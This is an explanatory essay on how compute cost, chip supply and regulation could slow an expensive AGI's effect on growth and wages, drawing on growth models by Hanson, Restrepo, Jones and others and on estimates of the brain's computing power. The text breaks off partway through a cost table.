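# How compute cost, hardware supply and regulation could slow the economic impact of an expensive AGI

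## What an expensive AGI is and what could hold it back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, regardless of what it costs to run. The same system could run a company's payroll, draft a lease and, given a robot body, repair a boiler. It could still change the economy slowly. Employers would keep hiring accountants if the AI matched a good one but cost $500 an hour to run, if it cost $5 an hour but the world had only enough chips to run a few copies per town, or if it was cheap and plentiful in a country where the law requires a human accountant to prepare and sign the accounts.

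Published definitions of AGI often mix ability with cost. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) groups this with other economic definitions, which require a system to do most work at or above human level and more cheaply, but don't specify exact limits on cost, supervision or time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that definitions also differ on whether the AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks, most or only some. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning at all. Leaving cost out of the definition is useful for the economic question, because it allows for an AGI that costs more than a worker.

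*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay written for a forecasting contest, reserves the term "transformative AGI" for systems that do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and are already in use on a large scale. This definition excludes conversational AIs that are as intelligent as any human, advise governments and write bestselling books, but need outsized computing resources to run. It also excludes robots that can do most manual labour but cost too much to replace low-paid workers.

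### What an hour of AI work costs

A developer pays both to train an AI model and to run it. Training takes weeks or months and produces the model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. Training is roughly a one-time cost, while inference adds a cost each time the model is used.

Both use compute, which means computing power or the chips that supply it. Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single step of arithmetic. Someone who adds one line of a shopping receipt to the total every second is working at 1 FLOP/s, while a modern data-centre chip runs at around a thousand trillion FLOP/s.

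The cost per human-equivalent hour is the cost of having an AI do the work a person does in one hour. Suppose a translator who earns $40 an hour needs an hour to translate a short contract, and an AI does it in five minutes for $3 of inference. The cost per human-equivalent hour is $3, because the hour is measured by the translator's time. If someone on the same wage must then spend fifteen minutes correcting the translation, the cost rises to $13. The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a task divided by the human cost, here 13/40, or about a third, and the person is cheaper when it is above 1. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their threshold at $25 an hour, counting all costs: inference, a share of the training bill, and a robot body where the job needs one.

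Software normally costs almost nothing to copy, but an AGI could be expensive to run, mainly because developers have learned to get better answers by using more inference. OpenAI's o1 model, announced in 2024, scored higher on difficult mathematics the more computing it did on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that human-level AI could therefore at first cost more than the people it could replace. On earlier trends, the first AI to reach human level would have cost much less than human labour, but each further tenfold increase in inference may raise the running cost by up to ten times. If human-level AI did start out that expensive, researchers could study it and heads of government could see it working before it had much effect on jobs.

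Whether this happens depends on how developers use the extra computing. Forethought also considers a case in which they spend it during training. They let a model work at length on many problems, then train a new model to give similar answers without the long computation. The new model performs better than the old one did without extra working time, though not quite as well as the old one did with it. To the extent that this works, developers pay for the extra computing once, during training, instead of for every hour of use. The cost would also vary across jobs, since extra inference helps most with problems whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming.

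### Price, quantity and permission

Price holds back an AGI for as long as an hour of its work costs more than a human worker's wage. In the model in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), firms gain a reason to hand tasks to an AGI faster once the cost of replacing workers falls to the wage. Even then, they only gradually close the gap between the share of tasks it could take over and the share they give it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public, is already too expensive for many tasks. However, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's rival model at under $6 an hour as an AI engineer.

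Quantity here means the number of AI workers the installed chips can run, where an AI worker is one running copy of a model that does one person's work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) writes this limit as a budget, in which the compute used by all tasks together cannot exceed the total available. If that total has a ceiling, people can keep some tasks because automating them would take a large, though finite, amount of compute. Forethought cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute for inference, the same chips could run 1 percent as many copies, or tens of thousands.

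Permission covers any rule that keeps a capable and affordable AI out of a job. Licensing laws are the obvious example. An insurer's requirement that a human engineer inspect a building before it can be insured has much the same effect, as does a hospital's own policy on who may prescribe.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each of these limits a separate step in their forecast. They put the chance of inference falling below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent, of chip and power production growing enough at 46 percent, and of regulation not derailing the process at 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplied together, these leave a chance of about 5 percent. The figures are their own judgement, and they concede that a method which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". The method also treats each limit as either overcome or not by a given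 date, although an AI can be too expensive for cleaning offices when it is already cheap enough for drafting patents.

### One job under all three limits

Suppose a country has 200,000 plan checkers, who read the drawings for new buildings and certify that they meet the fire code. They earn $40 an hour. A company releases an AGI that does the job as well as the best of them for $120 an hour. The cost ratio is 3, and nobody switches except for an occasional rush job at midnight.

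Two years later, better software has cut the cost to $20, and every employer of plan checkers wants the AI. The chips not already busy with other work can run 20,000 AI workers, so the AI can take over at most a tenth of the plan checking. The price also rises above $20, because employers bid against one another for time on the chips and each will pay up to the $40 that a checker costs. If law firms will pay $100 for the same computing, the chips go to the law firms and the plan checkers keep all their jobs. The price limit has then returned, even though the AI is as efficient as before.

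Suppose chips then become abundant and the AI's price returns to $20 for an hour's work. The fire code still requires a licensed checker to personally read and sign every drawing. If reading takes up 45 minutes of each hour of the original job, the AI can do only the other 15 minutes of work, for $5 instead of $10 in wages. The employer's bill falls from $40 to $35, and even a free AI would lower it only to $30. Repealing the rule at the outset would not have lowered the bill, because the AI then cost $120, more than the $40 the employer was already paying.

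A little algebra shows why the limits interact. Let *c* be the compute, in FLOP/s, that one AI worker needs, *C* the total installed for such work, and *p* the price of renting one FLOP/s for an hour. Then

number of AI workers = *C* / *c*

inference cost per hour of running one = *p* × *c*

Better software lowers *c*, which makes each AI worker cheaper to run and lets the same chips run more of them. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a model that runs on one chip costs $3 an hour. A model that needs a hundred chips costs $300 an hour, and the same warehouse can run only a hundredth as many AI workers. But *p* depends on supply and demand for chips. If chips are scarce enough, *p* can rise faster than *c* falls, and the hourly cost goes up.

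Laws can slow AGI's economic impact through their effect on *C* as well as through job licensing. If a county blocks data centres, or a regulator takes years to approve a power line for one, chips stay scarce and AI work stays expensive, even in occupations that no law protects. But a high rental price also gives investors a reason to build more capacity, which eventually lowers the price. A low price can then lead to new laws. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation to become massively more likely once AGI existed and its costs were falling, because people would fear for their jobs.

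### What would count as a transformed economy

Economic growth today is about 2 to 3 percent a year. At 2.5 percent, output doubles in 28 years. A transformed economy is one that sustains growth several times faster than this. At 10 percent a year, for example, output would double in a little over seven years. The exact threshold is a convention, but the definition excludes many changes that people would notice. An AI that raised growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent for a decade would leave the economy about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That would be an enormous gain in money, but growth would still be far too slow to count as a transformation. An AI that replaced the workers in one profession while the rest of the economy carried on as before would not count either.

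This test differs from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, which concerns what AI can do, at what cost and on what scale. An AGI could pass their test and growth might still disappoint if an essential input that AI could not multiply, such as land, limited output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the growth models and finds that the output they project after AGI depends radically on their assumptions, with explosive growth in some and bottlenecks in others.

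### AI in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. Agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models manage tasks of about a working week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains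 that a long horizon does not mean AI can take over whole jobs, because the test tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

People disagree about whether this amounts to AGI. In September, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done at a computer and so leaves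 out most actual jobs.

Trials on real work give the sceptics their best evidence. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an earlier model, Fable 5, completed 15.8 percent of a set of paid freelance projects to a professional's standard, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first appeared. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the work of the research institute Epoch AI. The best model met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee, so somebody still had to check and repair the output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including those two, reached the employee standard. Ability is therefore part of the present obstacle on work like this. Slow economic change in 2026 is weak evidence about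 price, quantity or permission, because people would still do the jobs that AI cannot yet do, even if it were free.

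## Economic theory: growth and wages when computing power is scarce

Nobody has yet seen a capable but expensive AGI at work, so any account of its effect on growth and wages has to start with models. Economists assume that machines can do human work at some cost, then derive how output and pay change as that cost falls or the number of machines grows.

### Expensive machines raise wages and cheap ones lower them

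An early model of this kind is Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2001. He starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

Here *Y* is output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour, *M* ordinary computers, and *K* all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Labour is the sum of human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The price of such a machine, *P*, falls at the same rate as the price of ordinary computers.

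While *P* is high, nobody builds machine workers. Computers do only the jobs they already do, and they complement human labour, meaning that they make each worker more productive. Wages therefore rise along with output per person. An investor will buy a machine worker only once the yearly wage for its work reaches

(interest rate + yearly rate at which *P* falls) × *P*

The second rate accounts for the owner's loss as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs $500,000, the interest rate is 5 percent, and prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. The machine must then earn about 40 percent of its price each year, or $200,000. At a given price, fast progress in hardware delays the purchase because buyers gain by waiting.

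Once the wage reaches that level, investors add machine workers until any further rise in wages stops, and from then on wages fall as fast as *P* does. People can still grow richer if they own a steady share of the machines. Output meanwhile grows much faster than before:

growth of *Y* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*q*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the yearly growth of general technology, *h* that of the human population, and *q* the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 1 percent for *a*, 1.5 percent for *h*, prices that halve every two years, and exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. Without machine workers, growth comes to (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. With them, the supply of labour no longer depends on the human population, so *h* drops out and labour's exponent joins that of computers, which makes γ 0.27. Growth is then (1 + 9.36) / 0.23,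 or 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

In this simple version, machines go from doing no human jobs to doing any human job at a single moment. A fuller version ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Machines first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest and move up the ranking as *P* falls. Each job they take makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The late stages could go quickly. Suppose the human advantage is only three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

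Hanson assumes that anyone willing to pay *P* gets a machine worker at once, so in his model only price limits the use of machines, and chips never run short.

### When compute and people do the same work

The shortage is central in a model by Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. For any task he writes

work done = human labour + (compute used / *c*)

where *c* is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work at that task. It is the same *c* as the compute that one AI worker needs, except that it now varies from task to task. If *c* is infinite, no computer can do the work. AGI has arrived when *c* is finite for every task, however large it may be. All tasks draw on the same installed total, *C*.

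The definition covers physical work by counting energy as part of compute and assuming that computers can control the necessary machines. It also covers work where people value a human presence. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch in therapy, so he gives therapy a high but finite *c*. Readers who think some patients would refuse an AI therapist, however good it was, will disagree.

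He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people or keeping order, is work the economy needs more and more of as it grows. If the amount stays fixed, its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding up growth. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

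Suppose only people do one bottleneck task, such as repairing power lines, while the number of chips grows every year. As chips produce more and line workers stay scarce, an extra hour of line repair becomes more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than the compute needed to do it, and someone moves chips to the job. The same happens with every bottleneck, because an hour of work at any of them takes a finite amount of compute, *c*.

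Once compute is at work on a task, an extra hour of human labour there frees exactly *c* units of compute for use elsewhere. The worker is therefore worth the same as *c* units of compute. If all work is bottleneck work, the whole labour force can be converted into compute and added to the chips:

*Y* = *p* × (*C* + *c*₁*H*₁ + *c*₂*H*₂ + …)

*H*₁ is the number of workers with one skill, *c*₁ is the compute needed to replace each of them, and *p* is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work that people still do adds another term, which is smaller than the value of the compute needed to replace that work.

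Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. If output were *Y* = √(*C* × *L*), where *C* is compute and *L* is labor, quadrupling compute would double output per worker. After AGI, chips can replace workers, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose it takes 50 chips to replace a worker, and an hour of each chip's work is worth $2. An economy with 20 workers and 9,000 chips then has the equivalent of 10,000 chips. It produces $20,000 an hour, of which the workers earn $2,000. With 99,000 chips, output rises to $200,000 an hour, but the workers still earn $2,000, so their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute.

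### The cap on wages

An employer who can rent chips won't pay a worker more than the chips would cost, so the highest possible wage is *p* × *c*, the cost of an hour of AI work. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a job that would need 50 of them can't pay more than $100 an hour, and a job that would need five can't pay more than $10. While a shortage keeps the rent at $6, it protects wages by raising these caps to $300 and $30.

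Pay can be well below the cap. Suppose a hotel singer would also take 50 chips to replace, but guests will pay only $30 an hour for singing. The hotel would not spend $100 an hour on chips, so the singer keeps the job at $30. Restrepo expects much supplementary work to stay human for this reason.

A worker might be able to check invoices, which would take an AI five chips, or calm frightened patients, which would take it 50. Moving from invoices to patients frees a net 45 chips, even if the AI is better at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo used to show that two countries gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently.

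Comparative advantage determines which jobs people take, but the cost of compute limits what those jobs pay. Restrepo compares people to a small country trading with a large one. If the large country is big enough to make both goods itself, its costs set the prices at which the small country sells. Likewise, if there is enough compute to do all the essential work, none of it has to be left to people.

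He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. He imagines a few workers withdrawing to a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would have been wasting their labour, which can't happen in a competitive market. But he compares wages with those in an economy that had no compute at all, and he assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. Real workers in such a zone would also need land, and would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo concedes that the argument then fails, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

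Korinek and Suh (2024) are less hopeful in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They find that fixed inputs such as minerals can halt growth and lower wages. Wages also keep falling in Hanson's model, because he assumes that each additional machine worker adds less to output than the one before.

### Scarce chips make the change gradual

The later part of Restrepo's chapter describes how an economy gets to this point, which depends on whether it runs short of chips or know-how.

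If employers know how to automate every task but chips are scarce, as they would be with an expensive AGI, they start with the tasks that need the least compute. While they automate a task, the pay of the people who do it falls, and those people gradually move to tasks that need more compute. As chips accumulate, each one becomes less valuable and total wages rise. Employers automate the most compute-intensive work last, when its wage has already reached the cost of the chips needed to do it, so nobody's pay drops suddenly.

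When chips are plentiful but know-how is missing, AI takes over each task as soon as a breakthrough makes that possible. Until then, workers who do the task may earn a large premium, because the economy needs more of it and only they can supply it. For example, line workers might earn $400 an hour for a job that 50 chips could do if anyone knew how, and their pay would fall to $100 an hour the day someone worked it out.

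An expensive AGI therefore makes the transition gentler, at least if all work is bottleneck work and more compute in one area makes labour more valuable in the others. Restrepo's proof requires both conditions, and he expects the real path to mix the two cases. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is faster, wages in their model can collapse even while people still do some tasks. A chip shortage makes this less likely because it slows automation.

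Scarcity also affects what the chips do. When AI can carry out research as well as production, an economy that starts with little scientific knowledge for its resources should first put a larger share of its compute into research, according to Restrepo. An office manager hoping to automate the payroll would then be bidding against laboratories. In the long run research raises growth to

growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

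where β, unrelated to the exponent above, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20 percent a year and β is 2, output grows 30 percent a year. Growth is fast but doesn't explode, because the model fixes the growth of compute from outside and gives AI no way to speed up the making of chips.

### Physical work could stay human for longer

Some estimates put the gap in computing needs between office work and manual work far above the factor of three between jobs in Hanson's example. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find hard, such as long division, are easy for computers, while tasks people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP/s for a language model's reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a robot that has to handle objects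 or find its way around.

Restrepo's compute cost, *c*, already varies by task, although the note presents this as its departure from his model. The note does add a ceiling on total compute and an essential physical task with an infinite *c*. No amount of chips can do that task, so the wage cap disappears. If physical work has an exponent of 0.5 in the output equation, workers keep earning half of a growing total. Compute growth of 20 percent a year then still produces output growth of 10 percent, enough to transform the economy.

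In a numerical example, automating physical work takes a finite amount of compute, ten million times as much as cognitive work. Compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows 22 percent annually, and people supply a billion hours of labour. The economy has enough compute to replace all of those hours in cognitive work (10²³ operations a year) after 11.5 years, and in physical work (10³⁰ operations a year) after 92 years.

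The ordering is more believable than the dates. According to an earlier part of the note, the world's AI chips can perform 10²² operations per *second*, or about 3 × 10²⁹ a year. Starting from that yearly figure and changing nothing else, the economy could automate the physical work in about six years. A billion hours is the labour of half a million full-time workers, and using a workforce of 3.5 billion instead makes the date more than 40 years later. The wait depends on the logarithm of the compute shortfall divided by the growth rate, so each tenfold increase in the shortfall adds 11.5 years at 22 percent annual growth, or 3.3 years if compute doubles every year.

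### Weak links

The 10 percent growth in the Moravec note depends on how well the economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 in the note's equation and in Hanson's, so abundant cognitive work can always compensate for scarce physical work, which isn't true when the elasticity is below 1.

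Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that the elasticity is below 1, so that the scarcest tasks limit output in the way that the weakest link limits a chain. With an elasticity of one half and two equally important tasks, the equation is simple:

1/*Y* = 1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂

In an economy with two tasks, output is 1 if people do two units of each. If AI raises the first task to 20 units while the second stays at two, output rises to 1.82. Even if AI could do unlimited units of the first task, output would rise only to 2. The second task now limits output, and therefore everyone's income.

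William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, as in farming, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Industries that improve slowly, such as live entertainment, then take up a growing share, so their slow progress increasingly limits overall growth. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100 percent, yet growth stays steady at about 2 percent a year and workers still earn around two thirds of all income.

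If machines take over the last tasks, growth accelerates without limit. If they also do all the research, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, unless new ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. Automating the last few tasks therefore has an enormous effect. An AGI that could do everything might still leave weak links, because some tasks would be too expensive to automate or because the law required people to do them.

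In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much the economy would gain if some kinds of work became unlimited and free. If those kinds make up a share *s* of the economy today and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ)

| Elasticity | Free software (2% of the economy) | Free cognitive work (a third) | Everything free except 5% |
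|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.007 | × 1.14 | × 2.7 |
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. Many of these studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3 percent while computing power multiplied, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. But these are measurements of past machines, and the table shows how much the results depend on the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI itself makes capital a better substitute for labour, which would move the economy towards the lower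 rows of the table.

The formula also holds the amount of all other work fixed. If accountants and programmers retrained as nurses and electricians, more of the scarce work would get done and the gain would be larger.

History gives the weak-link argument some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. On this estimate, most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more kinds of work. High prices and legal limits would slow the spread of AGI to new tasks. The estimate is fragile because it relies on a language model's classification of which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If automation was half as fast, the minimum rate at which machines outpaced workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to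 0.1.

Weak links can also raise pay. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalled a 2016 prediction that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job and the other parts have become more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

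Critics mostly object to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones agrees that growth would speed up once most weak links were gone, but disagrees with the critics about how long removing them would take. A high price or a shortage of chips would delay their removal.

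### Competition, endless compute and the absence of law

These models generally assume competitive markets, in which each worker and each chip earns what it adds to output. Trammell and Korinek explain that a firm paying less would lose its workers to a rival. But a company that owned the only AGI could charge $4 for chip time worth $2. The wage cap on a 50-chip job would then be $200, more people would keep their jobs, and output would be lower. A dominant employer could instead pay workers less than the cap, much as the only hospital in a valley may underpay its staff now. Trammell and Korinek also warn that their assumption of full employment may not hold if wages fall far.

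Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit. He notes that the world's computing power rose from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ recently, and cites an estimate that 10⁵⁴ may be possible in the long run. That estimate concerns physical limits and doesn't show that anyone will pay for the chips or the power stations. If compute stops growing early, AI may never take over some bottleneck tasks. Even if it keeps growing, Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns during an adjustment period that could be long. The wage caps would stay high during that period.

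None of the main results accounts for a law that forbids automation. In Restrepo's equation, such a law would have the same effect as an infinite *c*. Hanson looked at a related case in which customers insist on human service for some jobs and human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, however, work that makes up 5 percent of the economy would limit output to 3.6 times today's level until its workers became more productive or more numerous. A small protected sector could therefore slow growth modestly or restrain it for a long time, depending on this elasticity, which economists have never measured for AGI.

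Growth and wages would also depend on which jobs the law reserves for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even when machines could do everything. If judging is supplementary work, as Restrepo suggests, reserving it for people would reduce growth only slightly, while a rule that only people may operate power stations would reduce it far more.

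### Dates and magnitudes

Restrepo proves that compute will eventually do all bottleneck work, but this could take fifteen years or three hundred. Hanson's growth rate is just as uncertain. If the exponents are a fifth larger, output doubles in under 6 months instead of 18. To show that such growth was conceivable, he cited a separate projection from economic history that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

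Newer models have the same problem. In late March, Jones and Tonetti projected that growth would reach 9.6 percent in 2040 in a scenario where all machines improve as fast as computers have. By the start of May, Jones's figure for the corresponding scenario was 13 percent.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

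## Forecasts built on the computing power of the brain

In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to replace a worker, *c*, caps that worker's wage, but the model doesn't include an estimate of *c*. Nobody can measure it directly, because no AI yet does all human work. Some forecasters have therefore started from the human brain, which does, and estimated how fast a computer would have to run to match it. Multiplying that speed by the rental price of chips gives the cost of an hour of AGI.

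In a 2023 forecast based on the computing power of the brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AI doing nearly all work for under $25 an hour by 2043 at 0.4 percent. The judges of the contest they entered had estimates between about 10 and 45 percent. Neither author was a sceptic about AI in general. Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training, worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

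### Ten steps to a cheap AGI

They list ten things that all have to go right by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | AI still failed at driving and other everyday tasks |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice in the real world |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | A brain does far more computing than $25 buys |
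| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | The work needs about 40 million new robots a year |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Factories and power stations take years to build |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Fear for jobs and national security |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might advise people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
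| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Natural and engineered diseases |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Investment could collapse |

The product of the ten is 0.4 percent.

The $25 threshold is generous, since about 90 percent of the world's workers earn less than that. Robots are a separate step because an AGI that cost $25 an hour and had no body could undercut people only in the small minority of jobs that are done entirely on a computer and pay more than $25 an hour.

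The learning step could take an AGI years. A person takes twenty to thirty years to become a surgeon or an engineer, mostly through trial and error. A faster computer doesn't shorten this much if each attempt has to happen in the real world. An AI chef who adjusts the recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred, one after another, any faster than a human chef can. If AGI arrived in 2038 and learned at human speed, it would miss the 2043 deadline in most occupations.

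### Estimates of the brain's speed

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure in FLOP/s is only a rough equivalent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the exact timing of a neuron's signals and the chemicals around it can matter, and that chance also plays a part.

The simplest method counts synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is worth one operation. This gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Cotra raised to 10¹⁶ in several calculations as a safety margin. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts a similar estimate that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 2005. He took 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and allowed a thousand calculations for each, so imitating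 every neuron would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do, because a model of a region's function can leave out most of the detail.

The fullest survey is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Counting neurons and synapses, and estimating how much computing each one does.
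- Finding a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scaling up from the computing that job takes.
- Working from energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This gives a ceiling but says nothing about how far below it the brain operates.
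- Comparing the traffic of signals inside the brain with the traffic of data inside a computer.

The results range from about 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to do tasks as well as a brain. Later authors have mostly stayed near the bottom of the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ while warning that the question has "no canonical answer".

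Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the true figure is 10²⁰ to 10²¹. They start from Cotra's 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and add three orders of magnitude because Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial neural network of about a thousand neurons to predict the signals of a single brain cell of one common type. They add two more because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and a decision not to fire is also a computation, so counting only the firings misses about 99 percent of the computations.

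The corrections are reasonable as estimates of what it would take to imitate neurons, but weaker as estimates of what it takes to do the same job. A program that simulated the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator would perform millions of operations to add two and two, although the sum takes only one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that the hundreds of proteins in a synapse would be unnecessary if it only stored a number. But a synapse also has to grow, get energy and repair damage, and much of that machinery may have little to do with thinking. When critics raised these points, Sanders denied that an AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely. He also thought it would probably take many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron, and said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat.

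### From speed to cost

In May 2023 the leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, rented for at least $4.76 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a very large buyer could get it for $2.50, and that it would deliver about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work. The cost of an hour is then

(speed of the brain / 10¹⁵) × $2.50

If the brain performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, matching its computing power takes 100,000 chips and costs $250,000 an hour. If it performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, the cost is $2.5 million an hour. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip is enough.

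Chips also provide more computing per dollar over time. Nvidia's H100 provides 2.1 times as much per dollar as the A100, which came out about three years earlier, a gain of about 27 percent a year. The research institute Epoch AI found nearly the same rate, 26 percent, for graphics chips from 2006 to 2021. The last column of the table shows how long that trend would take to bring the cost down to $25 if nothing else changed.

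| FLOP/s | What the estimate assumes | Cost per hour, 2023 | Years until $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | One operation each time a synapse fires | $2.50 | Already below |
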